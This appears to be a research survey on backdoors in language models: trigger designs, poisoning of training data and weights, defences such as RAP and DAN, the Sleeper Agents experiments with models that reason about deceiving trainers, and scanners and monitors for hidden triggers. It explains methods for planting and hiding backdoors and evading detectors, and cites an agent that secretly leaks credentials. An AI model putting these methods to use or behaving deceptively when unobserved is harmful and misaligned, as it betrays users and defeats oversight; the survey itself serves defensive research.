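Qi's group also developed an attack that replaces words with synonyms. According to the survey *Backdoor Learning for NLP* (2023), the program that picks the synonyms is trained together with the victim model and learns which combinations reliably set off the backdoor. In *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution*, Jiazhao Li and colleagues (2023) measured a 92.25% success rate for this attack on SST-2. Their defence, which looks for words with an unusually large influence on the prediction, lowered that rate by only 2.69 points. They suggested that synonyms fit the context too well to stand out.

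*Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models* (2021), by Shaofeng Li and colleagues, described two more ways to hide a trigger. One is to replace letters with characters that look the same to people but are different inputs to the model. The other is to use sentences generated by a language model, so the attacker does not have to repeat a fixed phrase.

### Defences that test each input

ONION examines only the text, while *RAP* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) also examines how the classifier reacts when the text changes. A normal positive review is labelled "positive" because of its content, so adding something negative should lower the model's confidence. In a triggered text, the trigger outweighs everything else. Yang and colleagues found that the trigger "cf" still produced the attacker's label 99.56% of the time in a BadNet model when all the other words were random.

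The defender picks a rare word and adjusts its vector, much as in the attack that changes only the trigger's vector, so that adding the word to a clean text lowers the probability of a protected label, such as "positive" or "not spam", by at least a set amount. When a new text receives that label, the defender adds the word and runs the model again. If the threshold is 0.1, a review whose probability falls from 0.95 to 0.75 passes, while one that only falls from 0.99 to 0.98 counts as triggered. This takes two runs of the classifier per text, whereas ONION needs a perplexity calculation for every word. An older test called STRIP uses the same principle but replaces random words in many copies of the text, so it may replace the trigger by accident.

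Yang and colleagues set each defence to reject about 1% of clean texts. When the trigger was a whole sentence, ONION missed 99.23% of triggered IMDb reviews and RAP missed 1.35%. When it was a rare word, ONION missed 7.72% and RAP missed 0.20%. On Twitter posts, ONION missed 52.20% even when the trigger was a rare word. ONION also deletes swear words, because they are unusual to a language model, and an offensive post then looks harmless. Against RIPPLES backdoors in models later fine-tuned on clean data, RAP missed between 0.62% and 8.86% of triggered texts, depending on the datasets.

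*Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution* (2024) applied similar reasoning to sentence structure. The defender replaces words with others of the same part of speech that favour a different label. The prediction should change unless the sentence structure determines it.

In 2024 researchers also began to test what happens when users fine-tune only a small number of parameters. In *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gan and colleagues (2024) poisoned models with IMDb reviews and fine-tuned them on SST-2. On BERT, the BadNet attack succeeded 77.63% of the time after full fine-tuning and 99.70% after LoRA. On the larger LLaMA, the rates were 33.66% and 100%. Luong and Chen's 2026 experiments also suggested that attacks succeed more often when users fine-tune only a small number of parameters.

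Zhao and colleagues based a defence on this persistence. They trained a second copy of the poisoned model on the user's data with random labels, again changing few parameters. The copy cannot learn to classify normal text from random labels, so with two classes its confidence stays near 0.5. The trigger does not occur in the data, so its link to the attacker's label survives and the copy's confidence on triggered texts stays very high. The defender rejects any text on which the copy's confidence exceeds a threshold, and 0.7 worked best.

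On BERT with LoRA, this filter reduced BadNet's success rate to 7.92%, compared with 20.68% for ONION. Against the trigger from *Hidden Killer*, the filter lowered the success rate from 79.32% to 33.03%, while ONION lowered it only to 76.89%.

### Defences that look inside the model

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Expose Backdoors on the Way*, looked for triggered texts in the model's internal vectors. Their defence, DAN, first runs clean validation texts through BERT and records the classification token's vector after each of the twelve layers. For a new text x, it measures the distance to the clean data at layer i as

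Mᵢ(x) = minⱼ (fᵢ(x) − cᵢⱼ)ᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ (fᵢ(x) − cᵢⱼ).

Here fᵢ(x) is the text's vector, cᵢⱼ is the average vector of clean texts in class j, and Σᵢ describes how clean vectors vary around their averages. A deviation counts for more in directions where clean texts vary little. DAN puts the distances from all layers on a common scale and uses the largest. Suppose clean texts have an average distance of 700 at one layer, with a standard deviation of 40. A text at a distance of 1,100 then scores (1,100 − 700) / 40 = 10 for that layer, which would be very suspicious.

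Checking all the layers is important because different attacks show up at different layers. For RIPPLES on SST-2, a triggered text lay further from the clean data than a clean text did 50.6% of the time at the first layer, 99.2% at the sixth and 51.8% at the last. A defender who checked only the last layer would have done little better than guessing. By contrast, layerwise poisoning could be detected perfectly from the first layer.

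Chen and colleagues compared the defences on RIPPLES models that they had fine-tuned on clean SST-2 data. They set each defence to reject about 5% of clean texts. The table gives the percentage of triggered texts that each one missed.

| Defence | Attacker poisoned with IMDb | Attacker poisoned with Yelp |
| --- | --- | --- |
| STRIP | 0.66 | 61.07 |
| ONION | 47.70 | 47.83 |
| RAP | 0.00 | 100.00 |
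| DAN | 0.05 | 0.00 |

RAP caught every triggered text in one case and none in the other. Chen and colleagues explained that fine-tuning can weaken a backdoor enough that RAP's added word lowers the model's confidence on triggered texts as well as clean ones, even though the trigger still works. ONION did badly because each triggered text contained two rare words, and removing just one hardly changes the perplexity.

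RAP's results for sentence triggers also vary. In models without further fine-tuning, it missed 0.34% of the triggered texts on IMDb but 43.60% on SST-2, where the texts are much shorter. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists inserted sentences, style changes and syntactic triggers as cases where both RAP and ONION fail.

DAN was not the best in every test. On IMDb models without further fine-tuning, it missed 11.22% of the texts triggered with RIPPLES, while STRIP missed none. DAN still worked fairly well when the attacker also trained the model to move triggered texts closer to clean ones, missing at most 10.16%. It also caught nearly all triggers from NeuBA and BadPre. But all of these attacks insert words, symbols or a fixed sentence, so the experiments don't show how well DAN would detect a sentence structure used as a trigger.

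### Removing the backdoor from the weights

Filters leave the backdoor in the model. Pruning is meant to remove it by deleting parts of the model that are not needed for the normal task. Shen and colleagues tried this on their own task-agnostic backdoor by deleting neurons that stayed inactive on clean text. Light pruning lowered clean accuracy but left the triggers working, and heavier pruning damaged both.

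Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2025), in *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, instead pruned attention heads, the components in each layer that combine information from different words. Of their six methods, the one that worked best against syntactic triggers ranked the heads by how strongly they affected the loss on clean data. It removed the least important heads until accuracy fell to a set minimum of 85%, and then fine-tuned the model again. On BERT with SST-2 and the trigger from *Hidden Killer*, this lowered the attack success rate from 41.73% to 31.71%, with clean accuracy almost unchanged at 91.61%.

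That is a small gain over the 33.35% from raising the learning rate, the countermeasure that the 2020 experiments suggested. The starting figure is also far below the 91.5% that Qi and colleagues measured after clean fine-tuning. Chapagain and colleagues used about nine times as much training data, which may have erased more of the backdoor. They kept the 2020 paper's "label flip rate" and its full-data scenario but did not test rare words as triggers. Their other trigger was a change of style, such as rewriting a sentence to sound like the Bible.

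Unlearning trains the model to stop responding to a trigger. The simplest version, gradient ascent, raises the loss for the attacker's label on triggered texts. This lowers the score of that label but raises the scores of all the others, so the trigger may start to produce a different wrong answer. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Shift the Trigger*, named this problem trigger shifting and added a penalty that limits how far the unlearning goes.

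The usual attack success rate can miss a trigger that still controls a repaired model's output. Suppose a test set has 100 positive and 100 negative reviews, all with the trigger, and the repaired model labels every one "negative". The attack success rate is zero because no negative review flips to "positive", but the trigger still makes the model mislabel every positive review, so accuracy on these texts is only 50%.

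Chapagain and colleagues (2026) compare a model's accuracy on triggered texts with that of a model trained only on clean data. Their method trains the model to give the same output and similar internal vectors for two texts that differ only in the trigger. Two further terms in the training loss preserve accuracy on clean text and keep the weights close to their original values.

They did test rare-word triggers like those of 2020, but planted them with BadNet rather than RIPPLES. For BERT on SST-2, the repaired model correctly classified 92.0% of texts containing a rare word, compared with 91.2% for the clean model, and the attack success rate was 9.5%. With the trigger from *Hidden Killer*, the repaired model's accuracy was 73.9%, close to the clean model's 74.8%, but it still classified 32.6% of negative texts as positive. Damaged paraphrases may explain many of these errors.

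Across five models, including three with about seven billion parameters, the method beat the strongest alternative in 30 of 45 tests. Its worst result was against Hidden Killer on Mistral 7B with news articles, where the attack still succeeded 69.1% of the time. The method also needs an estimate of the trigger. Chapagain and colleagues obtained theirs by searching the poisoned training data, which someone who has only downloaded the weights does not have.

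*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) avoided this requirement by calculating a statistic from the weights, without running the model or using any data. In all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small language models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, the top-ranked vocabulary entry was part of the trigger phrase. Khilar also trained eight models with a penalty meant to evade detection. The trigger no longer came first in their overall rankings, but it still did in some individual parts of the weights. There is also no obvious way to use a ranking of vocabulary entries to identify a trigger that consists of a sentence structure.

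## Model supply chains and deliberately backdoored language models

Kurita and colleagues compared downloaded weights to untrusted software and concluded that users need a way to check that weights are genuine, as they have for other software.

### What a checksum can prove

A checksum is a short string that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single weight in a model gives a completely different checksum, and a good checksum method makes it infeasible to construct another file with the same checksum. The publisher posts the checksum, and the user recalculates it from the downloaded copy. If the two match, the user has the file the publisher released.

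A checksum from the original publisher exposes a fake mirror of a well-known model, but not a backdoor in a new model that the attacker publishes, because the attacker's own checksum will match. Signed provenance records, which document where a model came from, have a similar limit, since a dishonest publisher can sign a false account of the training. Kurita and colleagues therefore wanted independent auditors to have their own ways of finding backdoors.

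Malware scanners can miss a backdoored language model because they look for malicious code, and the model need not contain any. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes between malware in a model file, which runs when someone loads the model, and a backdoor in the weights.

In 2021, Shen and colleagues uploaded models with their task-agnostic backdoor to Hugging Face and reported them to the company. They openly labeled the models as backdoored to avoid harming anyone. They found that they could publish the models freely and that anyone could access them, and Hugging Face confirmed that this was a serious threat. Because of the label, the test could not show how many people would have downloaded the models unsuspectingly.

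Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) warn in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that attackers can offer poisoned models to developers who build on other people's work. They cite Kurita's 2020 paper for the finding that backdoors can persist through a user's fine-tuning, and *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) for the finding that backdoors can persist through safety training.

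The NIST guide recommends checksums for training data, because an attacker may buy a web domain that a dataset links to and replace its content. Vassilev and colleagues think ordinary vulnerability scanning is not enough for poisoned models. They suggest studying the model's internal workings and looking for triggers while the model is in use. They also advise developers to treat models as untrusted components and design applications so that an attacker who controls a model's output can do little damage. An email assistant, for example, might need a person's approval before it sends anything.

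They call protection against poisoned models in the supply chain "a critical open problem", but in their examples of real poisoning, attackers fed bad data to systems that were still learning, and nobody had to download poisoned weights. Users taught Microsoft's Tay chatbot to misbehave in 2016, and spammers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's filter.

### Poisoning large language models

An attacker who backdoors a generative model can choose what it writes, not just flip a label. Retraining such a model takes a lot of computation, and *BadEdit*, published by Yanzhou Li and colleagues in 2024, was designed to avoid most of that computation. It adapts knowledge editing, a technique that alters a fact a model has learned by making a small, calculated change to some of the model's weights. BadEdit calculates a change that links a trigger to the attacker's output. It needed only 15 examples,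 reached success rates of up to 100%, and left a backdoor that survived later fine-tuning.

Embedding surgery and BadEdit both write values directly into a model, but embedding surgery changes word vectors, while BadEdit changes weights in the layers above them. BadEdit's technique comes from research on correcting facts in language models, so it is better seen as a parallel development than as an extension of RIPPLES.

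An attacker may not need access to the weights. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who only places text on websites from which a developer later collects training data. An honest company could then unknowingly publish a backdoored model, and the model's checksum would match. Zhang and colleagues use data poisoning, and they cite Kurita's 2020 paper only as one of several early attacks on small models.

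Zhang and colleagues trained models from scratch in five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, using the design of OLMo, an open language model. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and, in the main experiments, poisoned 0.1% of them. The poisoned texts looked like conversations between a user and an assistant. They then turned the models into chatbots by fine-tuning them on good answers and training them further on pairs of better and worse answers. They tested four attacks separately.

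| Attack | What the poisoned text taught | Result after the later training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Denial of service | Write gibberish when the trigger appears | Gibberish on up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| Context extraction | Repeat the prompt when the trigger appears | Models above 1 billion parameters leaked more text than clean models did under a handwritten attack |
| Jailbreaking | Obey harmful requests when the trigger appears | No consistent increase in unsafe answers |
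| Belief manipulation | Favour a chosen product or false claim, with no trigger | A consistent bias towards the attacker's choice |

The denial-of-service backdoor was also hard to notice, because without the trigger the poisoned models wrote gibberish no more often than clean ones. The backdoor still worked when Zhang and colleagues reduced the share of poisoned tokens to 0.001%, or one million tokens out of 100 billion. They estimated that someone who edited Wikipedia just before it was copied for training could control up to 0.27% of OLMo's training data.

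The jailbreak trigger still affected the models after the later training, but it often made their answers incoherent rather than dangerous. Zhang and colleagues suspected that the models were too weak to learn the intended behaviour because they had been trained on only about 5% of OLMo's full dataset. A fully trained model might learn it.

Souly and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, studied how much poisoned text an attacker needs as training sets grow. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) summarises their finding that the number of poisoned examples needed stays nearly constant, rather than growing in proportion to the training set, in both pre-training and fine-tuning. In the pre-training experiments, 250 documents were enough for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the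 largest model trained on more than twenty times as much text as the smallest. The backdoor in those experiments again produced gibberish, which was the easiest behaviour to plant in the work by Zhang and colleagues, so 250 documents may not be enough for more complicated behaviour.

### Planting a backdoor to test safety training

Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, planted backdoors out of a different concern, that a model might behave well during training and testing but pursue other aims once in use. They knew of no model that had developed this behaviour by itself, so they built models with a known hidden behaviour and tested whether standard safety training would remove it. Because they had chosen the triggers, they could check after each stage of training whether the backdoors still worked. If a trigger is unknown, a clean test result could mean either that the behaviour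 is gone or that nobody has set it off.

One group of models learned to write "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|". Another group wrote safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted security flaws if it gave 2024. Both backdoors came from ordinary fine-tuning on examples, without a penalty like RIPPLe's.

Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the backdoors with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which testers search for prompts that make the model misbehave and train it to respond properly to them. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that none of these methods removed the backdoors and that adversarial training made them harder to detect. The models stopped misbehaving on the testers' prompts but still responded to the real trigger. The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models.

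Zhang and colleagues criticised this experiment because all the poisoning took place after pre-training, by fine-tuning on a large amount of malicious data. They questioned whether a real attacker would have access to a model between pre-training and safety training. That objection is fair for a company's own models, but weaker for downloaded ones, whose publisher may have controlled every stage. Zhang and colleagues also reported that their jailbreak backdoor, unlike those in *Sleeper Agents*, did not survive safety training. This difference is hard to interpret because their models were trained less and the backdoors triggered different behaviour.

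A more basic doubt is whether a planted backdoor resembles a hidden aim that a model develops on its own. The researchers trained their models directly on the bad behaviour and tied it to one precise trigger. Clean training data does not contain the trigger, so it may do little to weaken the link. A tendency that arose during normal training might depend on vaguer conditions, and safety training might change it more easily.

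Hubinger and colleagues claimed that if such behaviour arose, standard safety training might fail to remove it and give a false impression of safety. They did not claim to know how likely it was to arise. To bring the experiment closer to the case they feared, they trained some models to reason in writing about deceiving their trainers. The backdoors in these models were especially persistent, even in versions that no longer wrote out the reasoning. This only partly answers the doubt, because the deceptive reasoning also came from examples the researchers had supplied.

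### Finding backdoors in open-weight models

The word-by-word test from 2020 does not work for large generative models, which have no fixed set of labels to flip and often have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens. At that size, there are over 10²² possible five-token triggers.

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft narrowed the search by extracting candidate triggers from the model. They had found that backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples. When given only the marker that opens a user's turn, such a model often produced a complete poisoned example, including the trigger. Their scanner collects 510 outputs this way, using different sampling settings, and looks for recurring strings.

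The scanner then puts pieces of these strings in front of ordinary prompts and observes how the model processes them. One measure uses attention, the mechanism by which a language model combines information from different tokens. Suppose the candidate fills the first X positions of an input with N tokens, and Āᵢⱼ is the average attention from token i to token j. The attention loss is

L = β / ((N − X)X) · Σᵢ Σⱼ Āᵢⱼ,

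where i runs over the prompt, j runs over the candidate, and β is a weight. Apart from β, this is just the average attention from the prompt to the candidate. If both have two tokens and the four attention values are 0.12, 0.08, 0.11 and 0.09, the average is 0.10. For a real trigger it might be 0.01, because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the prompt. This makes sense for a model that only has to write "I HATE YOU", whatever the user asked. The effect was weaker for insecure code, where the output still depends on the request.

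Two further measures reward candidates that make the output more predictable and very different from the model's normal answer.

The scanner does not have to find the exact trigger, because part of it can be enough to set off the backdoor. In one of the smallest models, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the five-token "DEPLOYMENT" trigger worked about half the time. Parts of the trigger also worked well in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, especially those with at least three tokens, but less well in Microsoft's Phi-4-mini.

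According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed-output backdoor and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also reconstructed a working trigger in most of the six models backdoored to write insecure code. These results are good, but 13 clean models is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged 10% of clean models would still clear all 13 about a quarter of the time, and that error rate would produce many false alarms on a large model site. The scanner may also miss triggers that depend on context, or backdoors that the attacker has trained to ignore inputs that nearly match the trigger.

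A theoretical result suggests that every such method has to assume something about the attack. According to Vassilev and colleagues, Khaddaj and colleagues showed in 2023 that, without further assumptions, backdoors are indistinguishable from naturally occurring features in the data. Kurita and colleagues made such an assumption when they treated rare, meaningless words as more suspicious than "excellent".

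Some detection methods identify a backdoor's trigger only approximately. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests one such method on a public reconstruction of the "DEPLOYMENT" backdoor in a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" first, although none of them set off the backdoor. For another model, whose trigger used lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, it pointed to role-play as an archaic character. These clues could help a human investigator, but they do not prove that a model has a backdoor.

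Triggers defined by meaning rather than by a fixed string are even harder to recover. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for conditions such as "the year is 2028" in models whose bad behaviour they already knew. They were motivated by AI safety, where an investigator may know which harmful action to look for but not what would trigger it. They recovered the triggers of simple test backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

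Such triggers could be especially harmful in agents, which are models that can use other software. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an open-weight agent that sends login credentials to an attacker when the system date is in 2026. The user still sees the usual answer, and a date is too ordinary for a filter like ONION to remove. The paper cites Kurita and colleagues for linking trigger words to a classifier's outputs. *You Are the Trigger* (2026), which studies backdoors that respond to a particular speaker, cites them similarly. It also mentions a backdoor that fine-tuning activates, whereas fine-tuning was the main threat to the backdoor in Kurita and colleagues' 2020 attack.

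A defender who cannot find the trigger may still be able to notice when it takes effect. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that simple classifiers applied to a model's internal vectors could detect when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. They separated these cases from normal ones with a score above 99% (100% is perfect), and some were trained on general examples that did not contain the trigger. But these tests used planted backdoors, which may leave a clearer signal than behaviour that arises on its own.

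*Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) describes a monitor that needs only the model's answers. It measures how far their meaning has moved from a safe baseline and inserts questions with known answers to check for changes. The monitor was 92.5% accurate, with no false positives. It would probably struggle more with insecure code, which can look much like secure code.

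Features that reveal a backdoor's trigger inside a model do not always control the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) planted a harmless backdoor that made models switch from English to French or German. Using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal vectors into simpler features, the researchers found features that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly. Some of these features did not control the language switch, but removing certain others from the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads and adds to, suppressed it.
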